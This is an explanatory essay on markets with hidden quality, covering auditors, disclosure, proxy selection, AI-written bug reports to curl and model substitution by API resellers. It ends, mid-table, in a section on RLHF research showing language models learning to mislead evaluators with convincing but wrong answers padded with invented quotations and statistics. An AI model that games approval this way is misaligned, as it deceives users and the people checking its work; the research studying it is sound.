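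Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, find a similar effect when a certifier sets its own fee. If certification is very precise, the certifier can charge so much that only some sellers buy it. They note that 96 percent of the American dishwasher market carries the pass-or-fail Energy Star label, while only about half of American municipal bonds have a credit rating, which is given on a scale of around twenty steps. Dishwashers and bonds differ in many other ways, so the comparison illustrates the theory but doesn't test it.

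### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Models of certification mostly assume that certifiers report what they find. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) checked those reports by sending independent engineers to take the same measurements, usually within a few weeks.

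The auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, an air pollutant, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' readings. Many auditors had probably not measured anything. Plants paid about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost around $800.

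Dishonest auditors could already lose their license, and the rules limited how long an auditor could work for the same plant. But the plants chose and paid their auditors, so an auditor could profit from a reputation for leniency. Reputation improves quality only if the customer wants quality, and these customers wanted a report that would keep the regulator away.

The researchers and the regulator changed the arrangement for about half of 473 plants, which they chose at random. The new system had four parts:

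- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover proper measurements.
- Engineers rechecked a random fifth of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received about $700 an audit, and the most accurate half received about $1,050.

In the old system, 29 percent of readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limits. The new system cut such readings by about 80 percent. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement was not just a result of honest auditors replacing dishonest ones.

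The plants also cut their pollution, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the regulator's harshest penalties. This is stronger evidence than a change in the reports alone, since the purpose of the audits is cleaner air and water.

Some false reporting remained. In the new system, 39 percent of auditors' particulate readings still fell just under the limit, compared with 14 percent of the engineers' readings. The experiment also can't show how much each change contributed, because all the plants in the new system got the whole package. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher pay alone would do little if auditors could still accept money from the plant, and checks would do less if plants could still reward lenient auditors by choosing them.

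Gujarat reformed its audits in 2015. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research center that supported the work, reports that new guidelines require auditors to be assigned randomly. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that they also require someone to double-check the auditors' work.

Credit ratings show signs of the same conflict of interest. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was larger when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

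A certifier may also take bribes, although nobody has a reason to bribe one whose certificate reveals nothing about quality. *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) suggests that somewhat vague grades can sometimes help keep a certifier honest by making honest certification more attractive to good producers.

### Voluntary disclosure and the meaning of silence

Sellers sometimes already have proof of quality, such as a laboratory report. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that such sellers will reveal it voluntarily if they can stay silent but cannot lie.

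Suppose five sellers have goods worth $10, $20, $30, $40 and $50, and each has a report that proves what their good is worth. If none of them shows the report, buyers pay the average, $30. The seller of the $50 good therefore does better by showing the report. The average of the rest then falls to $25, so the seller of the $40 good shows the report too. The average falls to $20, and the $30 seller follows, and then the $20 seller. Only the seller of the $10 good stays silent, and buyers can work out from the silence that the good is worth $10.

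Here the pool of sellers unravels through disclosure. The best sellers leave it by proving their quality, whereas in Akerlof's market they leave by withdrawing their goods. Buyers therefore end up with full information, and every good still sells.

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that the chain can stop early if disclosure is expensive. If publishing a report costs $12, the sellers of the $50 and $40 goods still publish one. The seller of the $30 good would then keep only $18 by publishing, less than the $20 that buyers pay for a good without a report.

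It can also stop if some sellers have no proof to show, because sellers with bad results can then hide among them, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose half of the sellers at each level of quality never had a test. Sellers with reports of $30 or more will show them, while those with reports of $10 or $20 stay silent. The silent group's goods are worth about $25.70 on average, because the group includes untested sellers with better goods. A seller who knows the good is worth only $10 can then sell it for about $25.70.

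In Asseyer and Weksler's model, a certifier charges so much that only some sellers buy a test. Buyers then can't tell whether a seller who shows no result skipped the test or is hiding a bad result. The certifier profits from this because a test is worth more to sellers if they can hide a bad result. If every seller took a cheaper, less precise test, buyers would know that a seller who showed no result was hiding a bad one.

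Even if every seller can prove quality for free, disclosure works only if buyers understand why a seller would stay silent. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in a simple laboratory game. One player had private information and could reveal it or stay silent, and another had to judge what it was. The informed players revealed good information and withheld bad information. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

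The players who kept quiet were right, on average, about how the others would respond, and they withheld more when they expected less suspicion. In the example with five sellers, if buyers take silence to mean average quality and pay $30, the worst seller gains $20 by saying nothing and the second worst gains $10. These buyers will overpay until they learn from experience, and they may not get enough experience if they seldom buy such goods.

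### Restaurant hygiene grades

A government can avoid these problems by requiring everyone to disclose. In 1998, Los Angeles County introduced restaurant window cards showing the grade from the latest hygiene inspection. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that inspection scores rose and that customers began to respond to differences in hygiene. They also estimated that hospitalizations for food-related illness fell by 20 percent. Restaurants had become cleaner, so the fall did not seem to come only from diners switching to cleaner ones.

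The health result has not held up. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, used better data and found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before Los Angeles introduced the cards. Illness fell in Los Angeles as the outbreak ended, but it also fell in neighboring counties that had not changed their grading. The cards may still have made restaurants cleaner, but higher scores are weaker evidence of that than fewer illnesses would be, because inspectors may have become more generous once a low grade could drive customers away.

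### What all four remedies need

Warranties, reputation, certification and disclosure all depend on someone eventually finding out the true quality, and on someone losing money if it is bad. Someone other than the buyer can do the checking. In Gujarat, a team of engineers did it, so the people who breathed the air did not have to measure it themselves. The seller, the certifier or the auditor may bear the loss.

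The loss needed to deter cheating depends on how often cheaters are caught. If someone gains *g* by cheating and is caught with probability *q*, the loss when caught must be at least *g*/*q* to deter a person who cares only about money. If one in five readings are checked, as in Gujarat, an auditor who gains $100 from a false report must stand to lose at least $500 if caught.

This makes hidden quality hard to fix in credence goods such as car repairs. A second mechanic could tell whether a repair was necessary, but only if someone paid for another inspection beforehand. Suppose a needless repair brings in $500 and a regulator can afford to check one repair in twenty. To be deterred, a garage would have to lose $10,000 each time the regulator caught it. If it has less than that to lose, the regulator has to check more often. If even experts cannot tell whether a repair was necessary, no penalty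 will deter needless ones.

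## Whether hidden quality does harm when nobody exploits it

Hidden quality can do as much harm when nobody cheats or even considers cheating. In Akerlof's model, the used-car market collapses as long as owners' willingness to sell depends on how good their cars are. Fines don't prevent this harm, because they only deter people who would otherwise cheat.

In the earlier example, a unit of quality is worth $10,000 to an owner and $15,000 to a buyer. Suppose that a new group of owners with the same mix of cars arrives each month, and that owners and buyers all follow fixed rules. An owner keeps the car if the price is below what it is worth to them, and otherwise sells it. Buyers pay what the cars sold the month before were worth to them on average. From any starting price up to $20,000, the price still falls by a quarter each month, even though nobody lies or tries to outwit anyone.

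Suppose owners toss a coin to decide whether to sell. The cars for sale are then as good on average as the rest, so the average one is always worth $15,000 to a buyer. The price settles at $15,000 and the market stays open, although some owners sell at a loss. These owners think no harder than the ones who follow the rule, but their decisions don't depend on quality.

Hidden quality can shrink a market even when sellers know no more than buyers. In INSISOC's simulation *MEQU (Market Effects of Quality Uncertainty)*, quality varies at random and buyers judge a product by their own past purchases. A buyer who gets a bad item expects less next time and may stop buying without finding out that this estimate was too low. But one who gets an unusually good item keeps buying and finds out that it was luck. Pessimism therefore lasts longer than optimism, and trade can fall to zero. Trade recovers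 if buyers also learn from one another's purchases.

### Market results without reasoning traders

Economists have long asked how much market outcomes depend on anyone's reasoning. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) imagines thousands of travelers who leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random. Only one road has gas stations, and an economist who knows which one can predict where people will still be driving later. Similarly, firms that make a profit survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever their owners were thinking. The survivors may look as if they adapted to their environment when in fact it selected them.

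Alchian argues that selection by profit would work even if people didn't plan or copy success, though he doesn't deny that they do. But profit depends on what buyers can see. In the earlier paint example, a good can costs $20 to make, a poor one costs $10, and they look the same. If both sell for $15, firms with the recipe for good paint lose $5 a can and close, while firms with the poor recipe grow. This happens even if every firm keeps the recipe it started with.

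In 1962 Gary Becker made a related argument about consumers. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* describes his model, in which people choose at random among the combinations of goods that use up their budget. Someone with $10 buys between zero and ten loaves of bread at $1 each, and five on average. At $2 a loaf, the average falls to 2.5. People buy less bread when it becomes more expensive, as economists expect of rational consumers, but only because they can afford less.

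The economist Israel Kirzner objected that Becker had not eliminated rationality, and *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (Langlois, 2009) gives as one of Kirzner's reasons that Becker still assumed consumers who take prices as given. Sundstrom (2014) cautions that demand may slope downward without the market being efficient, even if markets can be "quite rational" when households are not, as Becker remarked. People who choose at random will often buy goods they like less than others they could have bought, so the first welfare theorem does not apply to them.

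Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, describes the design. Each market had twelve traders. Each buyer had a value for a unit and each seller had a cost, and the programs named prices at random between 1 and 200. In one version, a program could not name a price at which it would lose money. Markets with this rule achieved close to 99 percent of the possible gains from trade, about the same as markets of business students. Without it, they achieved at most about 90 percent.

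Gode and Sunder concluded that the auction itself produces most of the market's efficiency. Gjerstad and Shachat disagree in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*. Gode and Sunder had called the rule against losses a budget constraint that the market imposes, but no real market could impose it, because the organizers would have to find out what the good was worth to each buyer, search the buyers and confiscate any money above that amount. Gjerstad and Shachat therefore count the rule as rational behavior by the traders. They also find that prices fluctuated about five times as much in the simulated markets as in markets with human traders.

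Their objection matters for hidden quality because a buyer must know what a good is worth to follow the rule against trading at a loss. In Akerlof's market, owners can refuse every sale that would lose them money, but buyers can refuse only prices that are too high for the average car. Random traders do almost as well as people when both sides can follow the rule. When only sellers can follow it, the good cars disappear from the market because their owners refuse to sell at a loss.

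### Adverse selection when insurers can see the risk

Adverse selection does not require secret information either. Finkelstein and Poterba (2006), in *Testing for Adverse Selection with "Unused Observables"*, studied 52,824 people who bought annuities from a large British company between 1988 and 1998. The company had every customer's postcode on file but set prices by age and sex alone, as most of the industry did.

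Postcodes helped predict how long people would live. A 65-year-old man from an area with average education had a 10.7 percent chance of dying within five years. In an area where education was one standard deviation above average, his chance was 9.7 percent. If the company had adjusted its payments for this difference, the annuities of about one in nine men that age would have changed by at least 5 percent.

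People in better-educated areas also bought larger annuities, but only about 0.2 percent larger for the same difference in education. They may have expected to live longer or just been more cautious. Finkelstein and Poterba point out that the market is inefficient either way. The price reflects the average customer, so people from poorer areas get a worse deal than their own life expectancy would justify, even if the longer-lived customers weren't trying to take advantage of the company.

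Finkelstein and Poterba suspect that insurers ignored information they already had because they feared bad publicity and new regulation, but offer no proof. British newspapers did attack the idea of postcode pricing in 2003. The insurer Legal and General introduced it anyway in 2007, and within a few years it was normal. By 2010, a 65-year-old man in London received about 4 percent less a year than a man of the same age in Glasgow who had paid the same amount. In other markets, such as the American insurance marketplaces, the law keeps insurers from using what they know.

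Statisticians use "selection on observables" differently, to mean the assumption that the data include every relevant difference between the groups being compared. If that holds for patients who took a drug and patients who didn't, a researcher can adjust for the differences and compare the two groups fairly. In insurance, a trait that everyone can see can still lead to adverse selection if the insurer doesn't use it to set premiums.

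### Choosing by a visible proxy

In Akerlof's market, good cars disappear because their owners withdraw them. In a second process, the uninformed side selects whatever does best on a proxy, a visible feature such as a test score or a polished finish that it uses in place of true quality. Examples include hiring by exam results and training an AI system on human approval.

The two processes need different remedies. A subsidy or a mandate can bring back owners who have withdrawn, but neither helps a good producer who wants to sell but whom nobody picks. Selection on a proxy can raise quality as well as lower it, so it is not always harmful.

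Suppose a publisher receives 10,000 manuscripts and accepts the 100 that a reader scores highest. Each score is the manuscript's quality plus a random error. Quality and error both follow bell curves with the same spread.

- The accepted manuscripts have scores that average 3.8 standard deviations of quality above the mean.
- Half of that is luck, so their quality averages only 1.9 standard deviations above the mean.
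- If the publisher could see quality directly, the best 100 would average 2.7.

The accepted manuscripts will, on average, be worse than their scores suggest, but a manuscript 1.9 standard deviations above the mean is still better than 97 percent of those submitted. If the reader's errors varied three times as much as quality, the accepted manuscripts would still average 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, better than 80 percent of the others. This result depends on the bell curves, because if the reader occasionally makes enormous mistakes, the highest scores may be due almost entirely to luck.

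This publisher's scores do not affect how people write. In a second example, every author has ten hours, which they divide between substance and polish. The publisher values only substance, but an hour of polish adds two points to the score and an hour of substance adds one. An author who spends *s* hours on substance scores

*s* + 2(10 − *s*) = 20 − *s*,

so every hour of substance costs a point. Suppose authors' habits at first range evenly from no substance to ten hours of it. In each round the publisher accepts the half with the highest scores, and new authors copy the habits of those who got in. After five rounds, the average score has risen from 15 to 19.8, while the average time spent on substance has fallen from five hours to nine minutes. With more rounds it approaches zero.

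No author in this example has to respond to the scores or even know about them. The outcome depends on which kind of effort earns more points per hour. If substance earned two points and polish one, the same selection would eliminate polish instead.

The score can also look reliable for a while if some authors work longer than others. An author who spends six hours each on substance and polish scores 18, and one who spends four hours on each scores 12, so the publisher rightly prefers the first. But a third author who also works twelve hours, with four on substance and eight on polish, scores 20 and outscores both.

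In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom present a model that can explain why employers may pay a fixed wage even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentives. If a measure covers only some of a worker's tasks, paying by that measure draws effort away from the others. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get better scores but less of what the tests leave out.

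In the example with ten hours, an author who is paid by the score spends no time on substance. An author on a fixed wage who likes to divide the time evenly spends five hours on it. The employer gets more of what it wants by ignoring the score when it sets pay, if people do some unmeasured work without extra pay.

### How poor research methods spread among honest scientists

In science, selection on a proxy could do damage that nobody intends. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, simulated 100 laboratories whose scientists never cheat. The labs test hypotheses, a tenth of which are true. Journals publish positive findings, but they publish negative ones only when the study repeats earlier work. Labs that take more care produce fewer false positives but work more slowly. From time to time an old lab closes, and a new one copies, with small random changes,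 the methods of a lab that has done well from publishing.

In the main simulation, labs find 80 percent of true effects however careful they are. The formulas in the model then give these results for every 100 opportunities to start a study:

| | Labs at the start | Labs that take the least care |
|---|---|---|
| Studies started | 62.5 | 100 |
| True findings published | 5 | 8 |
| False findings published | 2.8 | 60 |
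| Share of published findings that are true | 64% | 12% |

The careless labs publish almost nine times as many papers as the careful ones, so their methods spread until nearly every lab uses them. They also publish more true findings, but they do harm because readers can't tell which findings are true.

In the simulation, replication slowed the decline in care but did not stop it. Smaldino and McElreath made half of all studies replications, and a lab lost 100 times the value of a new finding whenever one of its results failed to replicate. In a simpler version of the model, enough replication allowed careful labs to do better than careless ones on average. But some careless labs escaped detection by luck, and these had the best records. Careful labs' better average matters little when only the very top labs pass on their methods.

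Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, rebuilt the simulation from its description and confirmed the main result. They also found a coding error in the original. In the corrected model, labs briefly do almost nothing but careless replications, which are easy to publish, before returning to careless new research.

A simulation shows that the process is possible, but not that it explains real science. Smaldino and McElreath also collected 44 reviews of studies in the social and behavioral sciences. On average, the studies had only a 24 percent chance of detecting a real but small effect, and this did not improve between 1960 and 2011 despite repeated calls for larger samples. That fits their account, but it also fits the explanation that scientists knowingly choose quick studies to help their careers. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge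 that there is still plenty of good science, partly because careers rarely depend only on the number of papers.

Some proposed remedies change what selection acts on. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* examines two of these, open science and awarding research money partly by chance. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* (Tiokhin, Panchanathan and colleagues, 2023) proposes rewarding groups of scientists instead of individuals, much as animal breeders sometimes select whole groups. A scientist who checks a colleague's work would then get some credit for the result.

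### Signaling and screening in nature

The repairs for hidden quality can also arise without anyone designing them. In 1990 the biologist Alan Grafen showed mathematically that a display that burdens a male, such as a long tail, can be a reliable sign of his health if it burdens weak males more than healthy ones. Schooling must meet the same condition in Spence's job market. Females need not understand what a long tail indicates, because those that prefer long tails have healthier offspring and the preference spreads. Biologists still disagree about how many real displays work this way.

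Marco Archetti and colleagues argued in *Let the Right One In* (2011) that some organisms screen their partners. A possible example is the bobtail squid, which houses glowing bacteria that help hide its outline from predators. The squid cannot inspect bacteria, but it produces chemicals that harm many of them. Bacteria that glow may survive better because making light uses oxygen. If so, the chemicals select useful partners in the same way that an insurer's menu of policies separates its customers.

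### What strategic agents add

People who know how a check works can hide defects where it will miss them. Akerlof mentions that Indian housewives had to pick stones out of their rice, and that someone had deliberately added ones of the same color and shape as the grains. Gravel that gets into rice by accident would be much easier to see, and it would be spread through the sack, so a handful from the top would be a fair sample. A seller who knows that buyers test the top can put clean rice there and the stones underneath, so that the test finds nothing.

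Measures of research quality, such as the *h*-index, have the same weakness. A scientist has an *h*-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. Smaldino and McElreath describe researchers who wrote six fake papers under an invented name, filled them with citations to their own work and put them on a university server. Once Google had indexed the papers, the researchers' scores on Google Scholar rose dramatically. They did this to expose the problem, but this kind of manipulation is unlikely to result from careless methods alone.

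Selection without foresight can act only on the variations that happen to arise, and small steps may lead to a dead end. Alchian compares trial and error to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can reach the top of one rock but may never reach the top of the mound if it would first have to climb down. A person can look ahead and go straight to a trick that many small changes might never have produced. Others can then copy the trick without understanding it, so a few inventive cheats may be enough to change how a whole field behaves.

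Foresight also makes people easier to deter. The simulated labs could not anticipate a failed replication and take more care to avoid it, so even a huge penalty worked only after the harm had occurred. A real lab that knew the penalty, and cared more about its likely result than about having the best record, might have taken more care from the start.

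## AI-made work and AI services in markets where checking is costly

People no longer need to understand a program to write a convincing report of a flaw in it. A language model can write the report in seconds, but the program's maintainers may need hours to find out whether the flaw exists. The maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, have published detailed figures on how such reports affected them. Their lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that up to 30 billion copies of curl are in use, so a serious flaw could do a lot of damage.

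### Seven years of reports to curl

In April 2019, curl started a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Rewards ran from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. By July 2025, the program had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine flaws (Stenberg, 2025, *Death by a thousand slops*).

By then, however, about a fifth of the reports were "AI slop", Stenberg's name for worthless AI-written submissions, and only about 5 percent of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine. Each report took up three or four people, usually for at least half an hour each and sometimes for three hours. Some of the security team's seven members had only about three hours a week for curl.

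*Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes a false vulnerability report about curl from May 2025 that included a demonstration of the attack and output from a debugging tool. The supposedly vulnerable function did not exist in curl, and the debugging output was fake. Before language models, a well-written report was often a sign of careful analysis, according to *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026). Like tailored cover letters, well-written reports lost much of their value as a signal once anyone could produce them.

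The curl team asked people who submitted reports whether they had used AI. Three or four said yes before people stopped admitting it. Banning the worst offenders did not work either, because they could open new accounts.

Stenberg ended the rewards on January 31, 2026, and explained why in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). The share of reports that the team confirmed as vulnerabilities had fallen from more than 15 percent in earlier years to less than 5 percent in 2025. If the team spends a total of five hours on each report, it spent at most about 33 hours checking reports for each confirmed vulnerability in earlier years, and more than 100 hours in 2025.

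At first, far fewer reports arrived. In late February, *curl security moves again* (2026) noted that this might be partly because curl had also changed the site where it accepted them. On March 1 it went back to the old site, HackerOne, still without rewards. By April 22, as Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the team was confirming 15 to 16 percent of them. Almost all the reports showed signs of AI help. These figures mean that curl was receiving at least six times as many reports of genuine vulnerabilities as in 2025.

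That made curl safer but exhausted its maintainers, who have to fix and document every vulnerability they confirm. They accepted no vulnerability reports in July. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes their relief and mentions no known harm. Companies could have kept access to the team by buying a support contract, but none did. In May the team expected to publish up to 55 vulnerabilities by the end of the year. By mid-September it had published 45 and had at least 20 more waiting, according to Stenberg's weekly email of September 18, 2026.

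During one particularly bad stretch in October, curl received about ten new vulnerability reports a day. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that from October 26 people should report minor and medium flaws in public. More than 90 percent of the reports in recent years had concerned flaws below "high" severity. Public reporting lets attackers read about a flaw before curl has fixed it, but it also lets volunteers help with the work.

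In November the AI company Anthropic, which scans important free software for flaws, sent curl 45 suspected vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team confirmed five of them, or 11 percent. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs at all. The remaining report was completely wrong, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. The 11 percent is not directly comparable with April's figure, because curl had since raised its standard for what counts as a minor vulnerability. By December 5, Anthropic had sent 25 more findings, which the team put off until after its next release.

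### How far curl resembles a market for lemons

In 2025, curl had much in common with Akerlof's market. False reports looked like real ones and took almost no effort to produce. If one report in 25 was right, a $500 reward earned the sender an average of $20 for a few minutes' work, while the team lost five hours. The reward therefore attracted poor reports, which is adverse selection.

The curl team checked every report before paying, so it never paid for a lemon, but it lost the time spent checking. Unlike Akerlof's car owners, who know the quality of what they are selling, many reporters knew no more about the quality of their reports than the curl team did. Stenberg thinks that many of them sincerely believed they were helping.

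One possible remedy is a deposit that reporters lose if they are wrong. Suppose the reward is $500 and the deposit is $50. Someone who is right one time in 25 loses an average of $28 per report, while someone who is right half the time gains $225. The deposit would deter people who know how unreliable their reports are, but not those who trust whatever the AI produces, at least until they have lost a few deposits. Stenberg expected a fee to reduce the number of reports but thought it a hostile way for an open project to treat people.

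The recovery in 2026 fits the lemons model least well. In Akerlof's model, each car's quality is fixed, so the average can rise only if the mix of cars changes. Here, quality rose mainly because the tools that produced the reports had improved, although the team had found no better way to screen them. Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that made-up reports had practically disappeared since the spring.

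AI tools also began to supply working demonstrations of the flaws they found, which makes a claim easier to test. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of 120,918 bug reports from 101 projects, found that reports were more often valid when people had used AI to reproduce or diagnose the bug, though people who take that trouble may also be more careful in other ways.

Ending the rewards may have helped by driving away people who only wanted money, but that can hardly be the whole explanation, because curl then received more reports than ever. In Stenberg's informal poll, people from more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said they were seeing the same trend.

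Google's experience suggests that rewards still attract junk. Since 2022 it had paid for reports of vulnerabilities in the free software it publishes, such as the programming language Go, but it stopped accepting these reports on October 1, 2026. Google said that automated submissions had risen sharply and that the "vast majority" were not valid (quoted in Markovic 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

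So false reports were overwhelming Google's program, which paid for reports, months after they had almost vanished at curl, which no longer did. Two programs are too few to show that payment caused the difference, and Google may attract more opportunists for other reasons. The freeze also shuts out people with genuine reports, much as owners of good cars lose sales in Akerlof's market. Google has directed them to its other programs, including one that pays for security improvements, and has promised an update in early 2027.

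### Whether people can choose between good and bad AI systems

Customers who buy an AI service face a similar problem, because a bad system can look as capable as a good one. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people cope with this. Its 330 participants each made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was fake. They could make each decision themselves or leave it to one of ten simulated AI systems. A right answer earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents.

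Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and lemons 15 percent. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group, and participants were not told how many. For each number of lemons, one group saw only the systems' names and another also saw an accuracy score, which was high for every good system and for a third of the lemons. A seventh group, with nine lemons, also saw the quality of each system's training data and could identify the one good system with certainty.

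From earlier studies, Erlei and colleagues expected people to be right about 55 percent of the time on their own. The design therefore implies that people should hand over their decisions in some groups and not in others:

| Lemons among the ten systems | Accuracy of a system picked at random | Accuracy of a system picked from those with high scores | Decisions people handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
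| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% |

The last column combines the groups with and without scores, since the scores did not clearly change how often people used AI. When lemons were rare, people used AI too little. When nine in ten systems were lemons, people handed a third of their decisions to AI, although they would have done better by tossing a coin. They saw after every decision whether the answer was right, but their estimates of how many systems were lemons barely improved.

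The scores helped people choose better systems. With three lemons, people who saw scores got about 1.2 more answers right in every ten, and with six lemons about 0.8 more. This improvement was enough to offset doubling the number of lemons from three to six. With nine lemons, the scores brought no clear improvement.

Even in the group with full information, people handed over only 58 percent of their decisions to a system that was right 90 percent of the time. They earned about 20 percent less than if they had always used it. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may be overconfident, want to stay in control or distrust AI whatever its score. Better disclosure would not remove any of these causes.

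Unlike Akerlof's buyers, the people in this experiment adjusted too little to how bad the average product was. A market of such buyers might stay open even when most of its products were bad, and the harm would come from bad purchases instead of trades that never happen. The experiment cannot show whether this would happen, because prices were fixed and no seller could leave.

Its lemons were also unusually bad. On a yes-or-no question, doing the opposite of what they advised would be right 85 percent of the time. Real AI systems are more likely to be slightly worse than they look, which is harder to notice. A real lender may also wait years to learn whether approving a loan was a mistake.

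### Whether AI providers deliver the model they sell

Companies often pay for a particular AI model but see only the text that comes back. A provider can save money by secretly answering some requests with a cheaper model.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, looked for this among unofficial resellers, which offer models such as GPT-5 at a discount or in countries where the official service is unavailable. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. They then tested eight models on each of three popular services by comparing the answers to a set of questions with the typical answers of known models.

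In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. Two services that claimed to offer GPT-5 gave answers more like those of GLM-4-9B, a small model that anyone can download. When Zhang and colleagues tested the method on models they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged 3 percent of the genuine ones and missed 5 percent of the substitutes. Errors at that rate would not explain 11 mismatches in 24. Zhang and colleagues caution that a mismatch does not prove the seller meant to deceive, and that the other 14 services may be different.

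A customer might not notice if an AI service substitutes one model for another. One service seemed to answer requests for GPT-4o-mini with a small model called Qwen2.5-7B. The two models score almost the same on a test of difficult science questions, at 45 and 43 percent, but they score 14 and 3 percent on competition mathematics. A customer who mostly asked science questions like these would have little reason to complain.

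Buyers who get the right model may still get worse answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 percent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official service, but only about 37 percent through each of the three resellers, even though the identity test matched all three to the correct model. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why.

BazaarLink Research's *Model Substitution in the Black-Box LLM API Resale Market* (2026) found far fewer problems. Only 10 of 171 resellers' services showed any sign of substitution during two weeks in April 2026, and 2 of the 149 it could test repeatedly did so more than once. The study comes from a vendor and used different tests on different services, so nobody yet has a reliable estimate of how common substitution is.

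Methods for detecting when a provider has swapped the model are improving. In 2025, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* called software-only methods fundamentally unreliable because they needed many requests and missed subtle changes. A newer method, *API-TAIL* (2026), needs 200 requests, which cost less than 16 cents, and a few minutes of computing. In 13 of 16 test settings, it caught providers that swapped the model in one request out of ten at least 69 percent of the time. It wrongly flagged honest providers at most 6.9 percent of the time.

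Suppose 10 providers out of 100 cheat in this way. The test would catch about seven of them but might also flag six of the 90 honest ones, so a provider that failed once would be only slightly more likely to be cheating than honest. The test is cheap enough that customers can afford to repeat it, which would reveal honest providers that had failed by chance. But some honest providers add hidden instructions to every request, and *AgentProv* (2026) warns that these can change the text enough to make a provider look dishonest, so such a provider could fail every time.

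## What happens when AI is trained on the approval of people who cannot check its work

Before customers use an AI model, developers train it partly on people's ratings of its answers. Some of these raters can't tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct, so training on their approval can make the answers more convincing without making them better.

### How the training loop works

Developers call the standard method reinforcement learning from human feedback. It repeats three steps many times:

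1. The model writes answers to a set of questions.
2. An evaluator, meaning the person or system whose judgement decides what gets rewarded, scores the answers. People are slow and expensive, so the evaluator is usually a reward model, a second program that predicts what people would approve.
3. A training program adjusts the model so that it becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well, and less likely to produce the others.

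Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish among an answer's true quality, the approval it gets from a person with limited time, and the reward model's score. Training optimizes only the score. The problem of hidden quality arises because people approve some wrong answers, and a reward model that imitates them will score such answers highly too.

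Suppose a model gets half of its answers right and writes in two styles. Nine answers in ten are plain, and the rest contain quotations and statistics, some of them invented. Evaluators respond like this:

| | Plain answers | Answers with quotations and statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 70% | 80% |
| Wrong answers approved | 40% | 65% |
| All answers approved | 55% | 72.5% |

Suppose also that each round of training makes a style more or less common in proportion to the approval it gets. After 20 rounds, about 97 percent of answers contain quotations and statistics. Approval has risen from 57 to 72 percent, although the model still gets half of its answers right. Evaluators now approve 64 percent of wrong answers, up from 42.5 percent.

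This can happen without any intent to deceive. The training loop selects for a visible proxy for quality, as did the publisher whose scores favored polish over substance. The new style also weakens the pressure to be correct, because correctness raises approval of a plain answer by 30 percentage points but raises approval of an answer with quotations and statistics by only 15.

### An experiment with human evaluators

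Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens with real people. They trained small language models on two tasks with known answers, so they could compare approval with correctness.

In the question-answering task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it once with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments, and once with one based on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two AI systems. In the programming task, they rewarded the model when its program passed two simple tests, because people in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests to check each program. This reward matched people's verdicts almost as closely as those verdicts matched one another.

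They then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes and could run the programs. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| | Questions, reward based on similar arguments | Questions, reward based on Chatbot Arena | Programming |
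|---|---|---|---|
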